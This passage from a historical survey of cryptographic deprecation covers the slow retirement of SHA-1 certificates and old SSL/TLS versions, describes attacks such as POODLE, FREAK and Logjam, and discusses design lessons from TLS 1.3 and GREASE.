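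The 2011 recommendation had asked for the same change and achieved little. Chrome's warnings made long-lived SHA-1 certificates worse for buyers, so an authority that refused to sell them no longer lost much business to its rivals. Google could do this because site owners cared what Chrome's users saw and because it did not need the authorities' votes. Microsoft had similar power but first used it to set a distant date that it might change. Chrome's fixed dates also mattered because owners could work out which certificates would draw a warning, and the gradual steps let them see a yellow triangle before a red cross. The effects of the two companies' plans are hard to separate, but the figures in Google's logs kept rising after Microsoft's announcement, and the binding industry rule came within two months of Chrome's.

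In October 2015 Symantec tried to extend the deadline. *Ballot 152* would have let authorities issue SHA-1 certificates throughout 2016, as long as they expired by the end of that year. Some large customers had thousands of certificates to replace and could not change their systems at the end of the year. Symantec acknowledged that the extension would prolong the period in which collision attacks were possible, but relied on the unpredictable serial numbers that the rules now required. Sotirov and colleagues had called random serial numbers a "band-aid". Then, on 8 October, researchers published an attack on SHA-1's full compression function, the component that processes each block of data. Erwann Abalea (2015), in *The Shappening*, reminded the Forum that MD5 had lasted at least seven years after its first public collision. Symantec withdrew the ballot four days later, according to a message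 quoted by Gervase Markham (2015) in *Ballot 152*.

### People and machines that could not switch

The network company Cloudflare raised a different objection. Its *SHA-1 Deprecation* (2015) found that 1.69% of browsers among the company's 2.2 billion monthly visitors, representing over 37 million people, could not use SHA-2. The share was 6.08% in China and above 4% in Cameroon, Yemen, Sudan, Egypt and several other poor or war-torn countries, compared with 0.74% in the United States. Some of these people could not download a newer browser because the site that offered it required SHA-2. Mozilla's downloads had fallen when it switched its own site to SHA-2.

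Cloudflare and Facebook proposed a "Legacy Verified" class of SHA-1 certificates, which websites would show only to old browsers. The idea depended on modern browsers rejecting SHA-1, but they still accepted it at the time. As long as they did, each new SHA-1 signature gave an attacker another chance to forge a certificate that both old and modern browsers would trust. The ban on issuing SHA-1 certificates took effect on 1 January 2016, with no exception for Legacy Verified certificates.

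Payment companies did get exceptions. In February 2016 Worldpay, a large card processor, admitted that it had overlooked renewing some certificates before the deadline. It needed nine SHA-1 certificates to keep more than 10,000 payment terminals working (Gervase Markham, *Proposed limited exception to SHA-1 issuance*, 2016). Mozilla allowed Symantec to issue them. SecurityWeek quoted Brian Smith, a former Mozilla employee, as saying that Mozilla had "effectively reversed the economic incentives" by making it profitable for certificate authorities to work against its security rules.

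Browser makers then insisted on a more formal procedure. Ryan Sleevi (2016), in *SHA1 options for payment processors*, said Google would grant no exception without public discussion. Dean Coclin (2016), in *Proposal of a SHA-1 exception procedure*, explained for Symantec why the terminals were hard to replace. There were millions, the processors did not own many of them, and the last ones belonged to small shops and charities that seldom used them.

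First Data, another processor, applied that autumn and asked for an exception until March. Mozilla allowed new certificates only until 31 December, partly out of fairness to companies that had met the deadline (Markham, 2016, *SHA-1 exception request*). Symantec complained that TSYS, a smaller processor, had been given until 9 February. The card networks were part of the problem. Visa had told manufacturers to stop selling terminals without SHA-2 by April 2017, but it had set no date for retiring terminals already in shops (Markham, 2016).

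### Rejection and the public collision

Chrome's complete ban on SHA-1 certificates took effect around January 2017, after a gradual rollout. Mozilla was more cautious, because an earlier change in January 2016 had caused trouble for users behind network appliances that intercept encrypted traffic. It first tested whether a ban would cut Firefox off from its own updates, then extended the ban to more users in stages. Mozilla found that 0.09% of connections in Firefox 50 still went to sites with SHA-1 certificates. Scans of the internet found about 300,000 machines with such certificates, many of them payment systems that ordinary browsers never contact. Mozilla completed its ban with Firefox 52 in March 2017.

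On 23 February 2017, between the two bans, Stevens, Bursztein and colleagues published two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 fingerprint (*Announcing the first SHA1 collision*). The search took about 9.2 quintillion (2^63) SHA-1 computations and was more than 100,000 times faster than trying files at random. The first phase used 6,500 years of processor time and the second used 110 years of graphics-processor time, spread over many machines.

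In 2014 Google set a goal of getting the web off SHA-1 before anyone demonstrated a public attack, and Chrome met it about a month before CWI and Google announced their collision. In their press release, CWI and Google (2017) said that industry "deprecation proved to be too slow", which was true of payment terminals and much other software. Ballot 152 would have let authorities keep issuing SHA-1 certificates until eight weeks before the collision.

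### The remainder

Some uses of SHA-1 outlasted the browser bans. Authorities run a service that tells browsers whether a certificate is still valid, and they may use a separate, delegated key to sign its answers. The rules already barred authorities from signing these answers with SHA-1 using their main key, but still allowed it with delegated keys. In January 2022, the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC053* set an end date for that use. All 21 authorities and five browser and software makers that voted supported it.

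Ballot 118 had stopped authorities from creating new SHA-1 intermediate certificates, but it did not apply to existing ones, and some were still valid in 2026. Authorities were also still using SHA-1 to sign their lists of revoked certificates. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC097* (2026), which passed unanimously in January, banned SHA-1 signatures on new lists from 15 September 2026 and required authorities to revoke the remaining intermediates before that date. It still allows SHA-1 for computing certain identifiers because another internet standard requires it.

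In March, Dimitris Zacharopoulos (2026) pointed out in *Revocation of SHA-1 subCAs* that the summary table in the rules mentioned the end of SHA-1 but not the duty to revoke, and he proposed a correction. The deadline came 21 years after the first published attack on SHA-1 and almost 12 years after Ballot 118.

Federal agencies may still use SHA-1 for some jobs in which collisions do no harm, such as using a shared secret key to check that nobody has altered a message. In December 2022 NIST announced that it would end these uses too, by 31 December 2030, because attacks had become more severe. After that date, cryptographic products that still include SHA-1 as an approved algorithm will move to a historical list. Barker and Roginsky included a retirement schedule in their 2024 draft. NIST will keep the specification available after 2030 for use on older data.

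## Old versions of SSL and TLS, 1996 to 2026

Unlike a SHA-1 certificate, which stopped working at its expiry date even if nobody did anything, a version of SSL or TLS remains available until the people who run the software at one end of the connection switch it off. Many of them have had little reason to do so.

The publication dates in this table come from *Coming of Age* (Kotzias, Razaghpanah and colleagues, 2018), a study of TLS use over six years. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) issued the bans.

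| Version | Published | Successor published | IETF ban | Years from successor to ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSL 2.0 | February 1995 | November 1996 | March 2011 | 14 |
| SSL 3.0 | November 1996 | January 1999 | June 2015 | 16 |
| TLS 1.0 | January 1999 | April 2006 | March 2021 | 15 |
| TLS 1.1 | April 2006 | August 2008 | March 2021 | 13 |
| TLS 1.2 | August 2008 | August 2018 | None | |

The last two bans have the word "Deprecating" in their titles, but they disallow the old versions outright. Barnes, Thomson and colleagues (2015), in *Deprecating Secure Sockets Layer Version 3.0*, explain that nobody could repair SSL 3.0 because the fixes for its flaws relied on extensions, optional additions to the opening messages that only arrived with TLS 1.0.

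The IETF discouraged the use of TLS 1.0 and 1.1 before prohibiting it. In May 2015 it advised that software "should not" negotiate these versions, and almost six years later *Deprecating TLS 1.0 and TLS 1.1* (Moriarty and Farrell, 2021) changed this to "must not". One reason was that TLS 1.0 requires every product to support a Triple DES cipher. Another was that both versions rely on SHA-1 to protect the negotiation, so an attacker who could carry out 2^77 operations could tamper with it. Neither version lets the two sides choose a stronger hash function, so the only way to fix this is to move to a newer version.

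The ban also required amending more than 80 other IETF documents that referred to the old versions by number. Some still recommended TLS 1.0 as the most widely deployed version. Moriarty and Farrell accepted that the ban would cut off some old systems, and left operators to weigh the risks and decide how quickly to comply.

### How POODLE worked

Two up-to-date programs should never use an old version, because they choose the newest version they both support and later check that nobody has altered the negotiation. But some faulty servers dropped the connection when a browser offered a version they did not recognise, so browser makers made their browsers try again with an older one.

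Möller, Duong and Kotowicz (2014), in *This POODLE Bites*, call this the "downgrade dance". The three Google researchers showed how an attacker could exploit it, in roughly these steps:

1. The browser and the website both support TLS 1.2, but both also still accept SSL 3.0. The attacker controls part of the network between them.
2. The browser offers TLS 1.2, and the attacker blocks the attempt. The browser cannot distinguish this from a faulty server.
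3. The browser tries TLS 1.1 and then TLS 1.0, and the attacker blocks those attempts too.
4. The browser offers SSL 3.0. The attacker lets this through, and the two sides agree on it.
5. The attacker uses a flaw in SSL 3.0 to read part of the encrypted traffic.

The flaw concerns padding, the filler that brings a message up to a whole number of blocks. An SSL 3.0 server does not fully check the padding, so an attacker can replace it with another piece of the encrypted message. The server accepts about one in 256 of these altered messages, and each acceptance reveals one byte of the victim's login cookie, which keeps them signed in to a website. Stealing a 20-byte cookie would take about 5,000 requests, which the attacker can trigger by running a script in the victim's browser.

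Nearly all browsers still supported SSL 3.0, then almost 18 years old, when Möller (2014) announced the POODLE attack in *This POODLE bites* on 14 October 2014. Disabling SSL 3.0 in either the browser or the server would stop the attack completely, but Möller warned of "significant compatibility problems, even today". Google therefore recommended a signal that marks a connection attempt as a retry. A server that receives the signal can refuse the connection if it supports a newer version than the one offered. The signal protects users only if both the browser and the server support it.

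Browser makers then moved fairly quickly. Chrome stopped falling back to SSL 3.0 five weeks after the announcement, and Opera followed in January 2015 and Firefox in March. Apple removed SSL 3.0 from Safari that September.

### Export-grade ciphers

In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of strong encryption. SSL 3.0 and TLS 1.0 therefore included deliberately weakened "export-grade" options, which limited RSA and Diffie-Hellman keys to 512 bits. The government relaxed the restrictions around 2000, but many servers still supported the weakened options. According to Feisty Duck, a publisher of computer security books, an attacker could eventually break a 512-bit RSA key within hours for as little as $100.

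On 3 March 2015, researchers announced FREAK, an attack that could force export-grade encryption on modern browsers even though they no longer asked for it. Cryptography Engineering's *Attack of the week* (2015) explains that the attack begins when a browser asks for ordinary RSA and the attacker changes the request to export-grade RSA. The server replies with a 512-bit key, which the browser accepts because of a bug. Some servers kept the same short key for a long time, so an attacker could break it once and use the result against many visitors.

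The bug affected Safari, Internet Explorer, and Chrome for Mac and Android. Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015) scanned the internet daily for servers that still accepted export-grade RSA. Among servers with certificates that browsers trusted, the share fell from 36.7% on the day of the announcement to 6.5% about a week later. Such a sudden drop suggests that a few large hosting companies changed a setting for many customers at once. Among the million most popular domain names, the share fell only from 9.6% to 8.5%. Popular sites that still accepted it on 10 March included those of the US Senate, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the University of Michigan.

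Browser makers could fix FREAK by correcting a bug. Logjam, which Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2015) announced in May, exploited a flaw in TLS itself and affected all modern browsers. The server signs the numbers it sends for a Diffie-Hellman key exchange, but the signature does not cover the choice between ordinary and export-grade encryption. An attacker can therefore request the export-grade option and pass the server's reply to the browser as an ordinary one. The signature is genuine, so the browser accepts the weak numbers.

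The attacker still has to break the 512-bit exchange before the browser gives up waiting. Diffie-Hellman relies on a large prime number that both sides know, and most of the work of breaking it depends only on that prime. Of the popular sites that accepted export-grade Diffie-Hellman, 92% used one of two primes built into common server software. In *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2019) spent a week of computing on each prime and could then break an individual connection in a median of 70 seconds. They also found ways to make browsers wait that long. The attack worked against 8.4% of encrypted sites among the top million domains and 14.8% of mail servers.

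In both cases browsers had stopped requesting the weak option, but their users were still exposed because servers supported it. After Logjam, the main browsers began to reject very short Diffie-Hellman keys, which protected their users even when they connected to unfixed servers.

### Use and support after each attack

Kotzias and colleagues recorded details of 319.3 billion connections from universities and research networks, mainly in North America, between February 2012 and March 2018. From 2014 they could also identify much of the software involved, because programs differ in how they list the algorithms they support. To study servers, they used scans of the whole internet that began in August 2015. People at North American universities probably have newer devices than most, so the traffic figures may understate how much people elsewhere used old versions.

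The study tracked both how often connections used an old option and how many programs still supported it. The difference was often large.

| Old option | Attack | Share of connections that used it | Remaining support in 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RC4, a cipher | First attacks on its use in TLS, March 2013 | 60% in August 2013, almost none in March 2018 | 39.9% of client configurations |
| SSL 3.0 | POODLE, October 2014 | Insignificant from mid-2014, under 0.01% in February 2018 | Just under 25% of servers, down from over 45% in September 2015 |
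| Export-grade ciphers | FREAK and Logjam, 2015 | 677 connections in early 2018 | Clients offered them in 1.03% of connections, down from 28.19% in 2012 |
| Triple DES | Sweet32, the 64-bit block attack of August 2016 | 1.4% in mid-2012, 0.3% in 2018 | Clients offered it in 69% of connections, down from nearly all in 2016 |

Use of SSL 3.0 had already collapsed before POODLE became public, so the attack did not cause the fall unless word of it had spread early. The danger came from continued support, and traffic figures cannot show how much harm that support did. The researchers recorded traffic close to the users, where a connection under a FREAK or Logjam attack looks like an ordinary one, so the 677 export-grade connections do not show how many people were attacked.

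The cipher RC4 shows how a fix for one problem can later become a problem itself. After the BEAST attack in 2011, experts encouraged website operators to use RC4 with TLS 1.0, because BEAST worked only against the other type of cipher. Two years later, researchers found attacks on RC4 itself. The first ones were easy to dismiss as impractical, and browser makers did not start removing the cipher until mid-2015, after the attacks had improved and the IETF had banned it. Server operators had started to move away from RC4 about 18 months before browser makers did.

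Firefox removed RC4 in stages. From February 2015 it offered RC4 only if a first connection attempt without it had failed, from May only to a list of approved sites, and from January 2016 not at all. Kotzias and colleagues thought this approach had merit, especially the list, because it limits the risk to the sites that need the exception. A retry after any failure is weaker protection, since an attacker can cause the failure, as in the POODLE attack.

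BEAST also helps explain why TLS 1.0 lasted so long. TLS 1.1 was immune, but browser makers found a way to protect TLS 1.0 too, and people kept using it. Its share of connections fell from nearly 100% in early 2012 to 2.8% in February 2018. Patching an old version protects people who cannot upgrade yet, but it also gives everyone else less reason to upgrade.

The study's main finding was that software, especially browsers, adopts new algorithms quickly and drops old ones slowly. For example, clients offered TLS 1.3, the latest version, in 0.5% of connections in February 2018 and 23.6% in April, four months before the IETF published it. The finding fits the earlier years less well. The main browsers first supported TLS 1.2 in 2013 and 2014, at least five years after its publication, and it took six years to reach half of all connections. In APNIC's *Coming of age* (2018), Kotzias credited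 much of the improvement to a few large companies, including Google, Facebook and Cloudflare, that had become more active in standards bodies.

Operators responded much faster to the Heartbleed flaw in 2014. At least 23.7% of servers were vulnerable when it became public, and less than 2% a month later. Kotzias and colleagues point to heavy media coverage and the severity of the flaw. It probably also helped that operators could install the patch without cutting off any visitors.

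### Surveys of TLS 1.0

Later surveys give very different figures for TLS 1.0, largely because they counted different things. *Old TLS versions* (Kopriva, 2021) and *Changes in SSL and TLS support in 2024* (Kopriva, 2024) used data from Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices. *Thou Shall Not Pass* (2026) examined two weeks of traffic leaving an Italian research institute. Helme (2026) scanned the million most popular websites.

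| Date | What the survey covered | Result for TLS 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | Web servers that Shodan found on the internet | 50.15% supported it |
| December 2024 | Between 124 and 166 million internet addresses that answered on the port for encrypted web traffic | About 22% supported it |
| October 2025 | 50.7 million connections from the Italian institute to outside servers | 5,592 connections used it, about 0.01% |
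| June 2026 | 819,002 websites that responded, out of the top million | 106 sites connected with it, down from 512 in June 2022 |

The real fall was probably smaller than the drop from 50% to 22%, because Shodan's sample had apparently changed, perhaps by including more addresses that offered no TLS at all. In the 2024 data, only 44% of addresses supported even TLS 1.2, and support for TLS 1.3 started that year at its March 2021 level. Many of the addresses also belong to devices such as home routers, which show a settings page to their owner and have no public visitors. Within 2024, support for TLS 1.0 stayed nearly level.

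Helme's count of 106 sites seems to include only popular sites that had nothing newer than TLS 1.0. The counts for the different versions add up to about 647,000, well below the number of sites that responded, so the scan seems to have recorded one version per site, presumably the best one available. Many other sites may still accept TLS 1.0 from an old browser or an attacker. Helme concludes that the old versions are "essentially gone", which is true of their use on popular sites, but the scan does not show how many servers still support them.

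Even SSL 2.0 was still supported on about 0.25% of the addresses in the 2024 survey, 13 years after the IETF banned it. Kopriva did not think support for TLS 1.0 was much of a problem in 2021, because most browsers would no longer use it unless specifically configured to. That is reasonable for a browser without bugs, but in 2015 some browsers were found to have bugs that made them accept export-grade RSA even when they had not requested it.

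*Thou Shall Not Pass* also found that official advice was slow to approve new algorithms. Many servers were using algorithms with no known weaknesses that none of the four national guidelines it examined (those of Italy, France, Germany and the United States) had yet approved. An organisation that strictly followed its national guideline would have had to reject some of the newest algorithms as well as the oldest.

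### Deadlines that moved

In April 2015 the payment-card industry's standards council, PCI SSC, required businesses that handle its cards to stop using SSL and early versions of TLS by June 2016. Eight months later it moved the deadline to 30 June 2018, according to its *Migrating from SSL and Early TLS Resource Guide*. In *PCI Security Standards Council Revises Date for Migrating Off Vulnerable SSL* (2015), the council attributed the change to feedback from its members and from security experts.

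Business problems, rather than the technology, were apparently the obstacle. Stephen Orfei, the council's general manager, said in Professional Security's *PCI DSS deadline back to 2018* that people had expected the change to be technically simple, "and it was", but that many business issues had come up with merchants, payment processors and banks. David Picotte of the security company Rapid7 told eWEEK that the council did not want most merchants to fail their assessments because time had run out. A deadline that most firms will miss is hard to enforce, since the body that set it would have to penalise most of its industry. Picotte added that the council might bring the date forward again if someone found a much easier attack.

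The new deadline also set a low minimum. Merchants had to move to "a secure version of TLS (currently v1.1 or higher)", in the words of PCI SSC's *Bulletin on Migrating from SSL and Early TLS* (2015). By June 2018, TLS 1.1 had been out of date for almost ten years, and the IETF banned it less than three years later. A merchant that did only the minimum would soon have had to change again. The word "currently" did, however, let the council raise the minimum without rewriting the rule.

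The main browsers dropped support for TLS 1.0 and 1.1 in 2020. This hardly affected servers. Kopriva found almost the same level of support for the old versions in March 2021 as six months before. The removal put pressure only on sites that supported nothing newer, because browsers could no longer connect to them. Visitors to a server that supported both TLS 1.0 and TLS 1.2 noticed no difference, and its operator had no new reason to change anything. Chrome's warnings about SHA-1 had been more effective because they affected every site that still had a long-lived SHA-1 certificate.

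Cloud companies also have to deal with customers whose programs may depend on the old versions. Microsoft repeatedly postponed the end of support for old TLS versions on its cloud platform, Azure, and the dates eventually reached 2026, about five years after the IETF's ban.

### Why old versions stay

Neither browser makers nor website operators want to be the first to drop an old version, even if both would prefer it to disappear. Kotzias and colleagues point out that if a browser refuses to open a site that still works in another, users may switch. Operators worry about cutting off visitors with old devices. In 2018 about 0.3% of the devices that used Google's app store ran Android 2.3, which supports nothing newer than TLS 1.0. With more than two billion Android devices in use, that could mean around six million people.

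Some devices cannot change at all. Manufacturers put TLS into phones, printers and even light bulbs, and many never supply security updates. About 22% of the connections that Kotzias and colleagues could check came from client configurations that had not changed for more than 1,200 days, which suggests that a lot of software goes without updates for years. The owners of such equipment may not know that it uses TLS until it fails. A reader of Kopriva's 2021 article described a client's postal meter that stopped working after an update because a firewall was interfering with its TLS 1.0 connection. Exempting that one device from the firewall's checks fixed the problem.

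Operators who do not record which versions their visitors use cannot know how many people would be affected by switching one off. In early 2018 about a quarter of servers still supported SSL 3.0, although fewer than one connection in 10,000 used it, which suggests that many operators never checked. Other settings look like mistakes. The website of one of Iran's largest banks chose RC4 even when the browser offered much stronger ciphers, but used a modern one if the browser did not offer RC4. Some phone apps, including one meant to protect people from identity theft, offered to connect without encryption.

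An operator who switches off an old version has to deal with the complaints, while visitors lose their passwords or login cookies if it stays on. A company that hosts many sites can make the change once for all of them, which spreads the effort. Helme attributes much of the recent progress among popular sites to new default settings at hosting companies, content-delivery networks and browser makers, which often required no action by the sites' owners.

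## Rules for making algorithms replaceable, 2015 to 2026

A system has cryptographic agility if its owners can replace an algorithm without rebuilding the system or interrupting its work. In 2015 the IETF adopted Housley's guide to designing protocols this way, and in December 2025 NIST published similar advice from Barker and colleagues. The two documents agree on nearly everything, but Housley helped write both, so their agreement is weak evidence that the advice works. Better evidence comes from TLS 1.3, which had to work with millions of servers and network devices its designers did not control.

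### Labels and companion documents

A protocol needs at least a numeric label for each algorithm, so that the other side can identify which one is in use. Designers can then add an algorithm by registering another number. Without labels, they have to publish a new version of the whole protocol, which is much more work for a standards body. Housley advises against ever changing or removing a registered number, although the registry should mark outdated entries as deprecated.

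Designers also have to decide whether each label covers one algorithm or a whole suite. TLS has traditionally labeled whole suites, while IKEv2, which sets up keys for private networks, labels each algorithm separately. Suite labels let experts check every combination in advance, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Four ciphers, three hash functions and five methods of key exchange need 12 labels if each algorithm has its own, but 60 if each combination does. With separate labels, the software has to work out during each connection which combinations are acceptable. Both approaches have worked in practice.

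Older TLS suites specified Diffie-Hellman key exchange without a key length. Operators could therefore move to longer keys without waiting for a new suite, but a server could not detect whether the client supported them, and old versions of Java did not. Barker and colleagues conclude that the two sides should negotiate anything the suite does not specify, including key length.

The list of algorithms that every product must support is kept in a companion document, so that a committee can revise the list without reopening the protocol description. TLS 1.0 put its Triple DES requirement in the main text, so changing that requirement meant reopening the protocol description.

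### Required algorithms, fallbacks and early warning

A mandatory-to-implement algorithm is one that every product must support, so that any two products can communicate. Housley wants standards bodies to require only a few of these and to replace them well before they become breakable. The IETF cannot force anyone to comply. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Cryptographic Agility and Interoperability* (2017), Housley compared the penalty for omitting a mandatory algorithm to a place in a "Hall of Shame".

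Ideally a protocol would have two required suites, so that a replacement is already installed if the first one fails. The two must differ enough that one mathematical advance does not break both. Products also need to use the second suite regularly, or nobody will notice its bugs. Housley admits that this is hard when each suite needs its own certificate, and that administrators get little or no advice on how to switch. A fallback can also fail, as RC4 did after people turned to it to avoid the BEAST attack.

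Early warning matters because replacement is slow even when a successor is ready. Moving from SHA-1 to SHA-256 took more than five years from specification to widespread use. Many software makers included the new function only in their next major release, which administrators then had to install and configure. For many consumer devices, the update was hard to find or did not exist.

IETF standards grade each algorithm with words such as MUST, SHOULD and MAY. A document from 2005 added three grades that also give a forecast:

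- SHOULD+ marks a recommended algorithm that will probably become mandatory.
- SHOULD- marks a recommended algorithm that will probably lose that status.
- MUST- marks a mandatory algorithm that the committee expects to downgrade.

A chip maker can use these grades to decide what to build into a product that will sell for years. But unlike NIST's schedule for key strengths, the grades have no dates, and the SHA-1 record suggests that many companies wait for a date before they act. Barker and colleagues cite the email-encryption standard S/MIME as an example of a timely change. S/MIME added AES in 2004 and made it mandatory in 2010, while the older algorithms were still adequate. Even so, the requirement came nine years after NIST standardised AES.

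The algorithm that protects the negotiation against downgrade attacks will also weaken over time, as SHA-1 did, so Barker and colleagues want it to be at least as strong as any suite the protocol may later offer.

The last piece of advice is to measure which algorithms people still use and remove the rest. S/MIME lets mail programs list the algorithms they accept, so a sender can switch to a new one as soon as all the recipients' programs list it. Many protocols have no such feature, and the long support for SSL 3.0 suggests that operators often don't use the measurements available to them. The person who switches off an old algorithm also tends to get the blame when something stops working, becoming "the bad guy", as Housley put it at the National Academies workshop.

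### Many options or one

Some engineers want protocols to offer many algorithms because users have different needs. Housley told the workshop about Russian banks that could not offer online banking because Russian rules required the country's own GOST algorithms, which TLS did not include. He helped to get them added because he thought that if he refused, someone would probably build a rival, flawed version of TLS. Needs also vary by device, since many small devices have chips for one way of using AES, while fast computers work better with another.

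David McGrew of Cisco warned the same workshop that each new option benefits the people who want it, but its complexity is a hidden burden on everyone who writes, tests or configures the software. McGrew had examined the flaws reported in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, between 2002 and 2016. Programming errors far outnumbered weaknesses in the algorithms, and a "horrifying number" of flaws came from attempts to fix earlier ones. Extra algorithms protect against weaknesses in the algorithms, but they also add code that can contain the more common programming errors.

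Options are also hard to withdraw. By version 1.2, TLS had accumulated 319 cipher suites, many of them outdated and insecure, according to Packt's *TLS version 1.3*. The FREAK and Logjam attacks both exploited outdated suites.

Other engineers would offer no choice of algorithms. Jason Donenfeld designed WireGuard, a protocol for encrypted links between computers, with one cipher, one hash function and one method of key exchange. If any of them fails, the developers have to publish a new version and users have to update both ends. Until one fails, an attacker cannot force a connection to use a weaker option, and an administrator cannot choose a bad setting. Housley accepts that a single suite makes a protocol simpler and spares administrators from choosing algorithms.

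His counterexample is Wired Equivalent Privacy (WEP), the only encryption in the first Wi-Fi standard. Its designers tied many details of the protocol to one algorithm. When WEP turned out to be weak, the industry had to specify, build and distribute a replacement. The protocol's dependence on that algorithm and the need to keep old equipment working made this harder.

WEP is an imperfect test of the fixed approach because it was badly designed. Housley said at the workshop that cryptographers had not bothered to review it, since its 40-bit keys were already breakable, and that a later variant with 128-bit keys was still highly flawed. Having only one option made the flaws much more expensive to fix, but did not cause them.

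WireGuard's approach suits an organisation that runs both ends of a link and can update them quickly. It suits Wi-Fi less well, because the devices have many different manufacturers and owners. For products that will stay in use for a decade or more, McGrew considered a conservative first choice of algorithm more important than agility. Barker and colleagues give similar advice for hardware that nobody can update.

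Housley's compromise is a small set of algorithms, preferably with a fallback. A protocol with one fixed suite still needs a version number so that its users can move to the next suite. Software also has to correctly handle version numbers it doesn't recognize, which a lot of TLS software failed to do.

### TLS 1.3 and the version number

*The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (Rescorla, 2018), which the IETF published in August 2018, defines five cipher suites, one of which is normally mandatory. Part of the drop from 319 came from a change in what a suite includes. A TLS 1.3 suite no longer specifies the methods of key exchange and signature, which the two sides now negotiate separately. The designers also removed whole families of algorithms, including older forms of key exchange that would let a thief who stole a server's private key decrypt traffic recorded earlier.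 All the remaining ciphers detect tampering as well as hiding the data.

In earlier versions, the browser began by sending the number of the newest version it supported. These numbers continued from SSL 3.0, so TLS 1.2 was 3.3 and TLS 1.3 was going to be 3.4. A server that supported only TLS 1.2 should have replied with 3.3 and continued the connection. But as Cloudflare's Nick Sullivan explains in *Why TLS 1.3 isn't in browsers yet*, many servers disconnected instead. Several scans in 2016 found failure rates above 3%. Servers had reacted the same way to TLS 1.2, which was why browsers had started the retries that made POODLE possible. Developers could not easily notice the mistake, because their servers worked until browsers sent a higher number.

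David Benjamin proposed a workaround. The browser would keep sending 3.3 in the old field and put the versions it really supported in a new list, which old servers would ignore. The designers adopted this in September 2016, and most servers accepted it.

In February 2017 Chrome and Firefox tried TLS 1.3 on some of their users, and far more connections failed than expected. This time the cause was middleboxes, devices that companies and mobile networks place between users and websites to inspect or filter traffic. Some of them relied on fields that had been in the protocol since SSL 3.0 but that TLS 1.3 had removed.

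In October, Rescorla (2017) gave the designers two options in *Update on TLS 1.3 Middlebox Issues*. Browsers could go back to retrying with TLS 1.2, or the designers could make small changes to TLS 1.3 so that middleboxes would accept it. They chose the second. Following a suggestion from Kyle Nekritz of Facebook, they made TLS 1.3 look like TLS 1.2 by restoring the missing fields and filling them with meaningless or empty values. According to Cloudflare, the start of a new connection now looked to a middlebox like the resumption of an earlier one. The changes did not affect the encryption.

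| Trial reported by Sullivan | Successful connections with TLS 1.2 | Successful connections with TLS 1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox to Cloudflare, original design | 97.8% | 96.1% |
| Chrome to Gmail, original design | 98.3% | 92.3% |
| Firefox, disguised design | 98.42% | 98.37% |
| Chrome, disguised design | 98.6% | 98.8% |

With the disguise, TLS 1.3 failed about as often as TLS 1.2, and browsers could switch it on without bringing back the retries. TLS 1.3's share of connections to Cloudflare's sites rose from 0.06% in December 2017 to between 5% and 6% by May 2018. But the disguise permanently added useless fields, which every new product has to include because some old devices were faulty.

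Ristic (2016), who had been following these failures, concluded that protocols should never use explicit version numbers. That seems too strong, since TLS 1.3 still uses them. It puts them in a list, and software that routinely handles lists of options is more likely to skip an entry it does not recognise.

### Keeping an extension point working

An extension point is a place in a protocol where designers can add something new later. Google's Adam Langley compared an unused one to a door hinge that rusts shut, and advised designers to "have one joint and keep it well oiled". David Benjamin (2020), in *Applying Generate Random Extensions And Sustain Extensibility (GREASE) to TLS Extensibility*, described how to do this:

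1. The IETF reserves a set of values that will never mean anything, including 16 fake version numbers.
2. A browser picks one or more at random and adds them to the real options it offers.
3. A correct server ignores the values it does not know and chooses a real option.
4. A faulty server rejects the connection, so its developers find the mistake before many people have installed the software.

The values are random so that developers write software that ignores all unknown values, rather than only one familiar value. Benjamin also warns browser makers not to retry a failed connection without the fake value, since that would hide the fault again.

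Thomson and Pauly (2021), in *Long-Term Viability of Protocol Extension Mechanisms*, argue more generally from several internet protocols that even a well-designed extension point rarely stays usable unless people keep using it. Engineers regularly invent new email header fields, for example, so mail software is built to skip those it does not recognise. The TLS field in which a browser names the website it wants was supposed to allow several kinds of name, but the IETF only ever standardised one. Software now handles the field so inconsistently that engineers have given up on adding another kind, although its design was much the same as that of other TLS extensions that work well.

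Fake values are only a partial substitute for real use, because they test whether software ignores something unknown, but not whether it could handle a real new feature. Thomson and Pauly note that nobody has shown how well the method works outside TLS. The method would not have helped with the old version field, which holds a single number rather than a list. Sullivan adds that it was meant for servers and may not reveal faults in middleboxes. It also missed a fault in some printers, whose software used the number 40 for an experimental extension. The designers of TLS 1.3 had given the same number to part of the key exchange, and testing with random reserved values would never have exposed the clash.

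Engineers can sometimes restore an extension point that has become unusable. Some servers in the domain name system (DNS), which translates website names into numerical addresses, mishandled an extension, so other software switched it off when communicating with them. In 2019 the main operators removed this workaround on an agreed date. They could do this because most servers already used the extension, but it took a great deal of coordination and left a small number of servers unreachable for most people.

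### How quickly TLS 1.3 spread

*Tracking the deployment of TLS 1.3 on the Web* (Holz, Hiller and colleagues, 2020) found that TLS 1.3 accounted for 19.5% of connections on the North American research networks studied, fifteen months after the protocol was published. TLS 1.2 hardly appeared in the same data until almost five years after its own publication. Attacks on older ciphers then led operators to adopt it, but no comparable attack drove the move from TLS 1.2 to TLS 1.3.

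Holz and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the web's concentration in a few companies. In May 2019 Cloudflare alone served about 60% of the popular sites that supported TLS 1.3. Google and Facebook together received 77% of the TLS 1.3 connections in the traffic data. Facebook could test each draft by changing its own apps and servers at the same time. Amazon, however, received 29% of all TLS connections but only 0.3% of those that used TLS 1.3, and GoDaddy, one of the largest website hosts, had barely started deploying it by November. Government sites had the lowest support among the categories of popular site that the researchers compared.

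Disguising TLS 1.3 as an older version let operators switch it on without losing users, but it spread quickly because a few operators could decide for millions of sites. An equally good design would probably spread much more slowly if each user had to decide separately.

TLS 1.2 remains in use despite the success of TLS 1.3. Until recently, IETF guidance required software to support TLS 1.2 and only recommended TLS 1.3. In July 2026, *New Protocols Using TLS Must Require TLS 1.3* (Salz and Aviram, 2026) reversed this for new protocols, which must now use TLS 1.3 by default but may also offer TLS 1.2. Existing systems may keep TLS 1.2, and administrators can still configure it safely, though with more effort. But the IETF's TLS group no longer develops it, so anyone who wants the new quantum-resistant algorithms has a reason to switch to TLS 1.3, even without a ban on the older version.

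### Programs that name one algorithm

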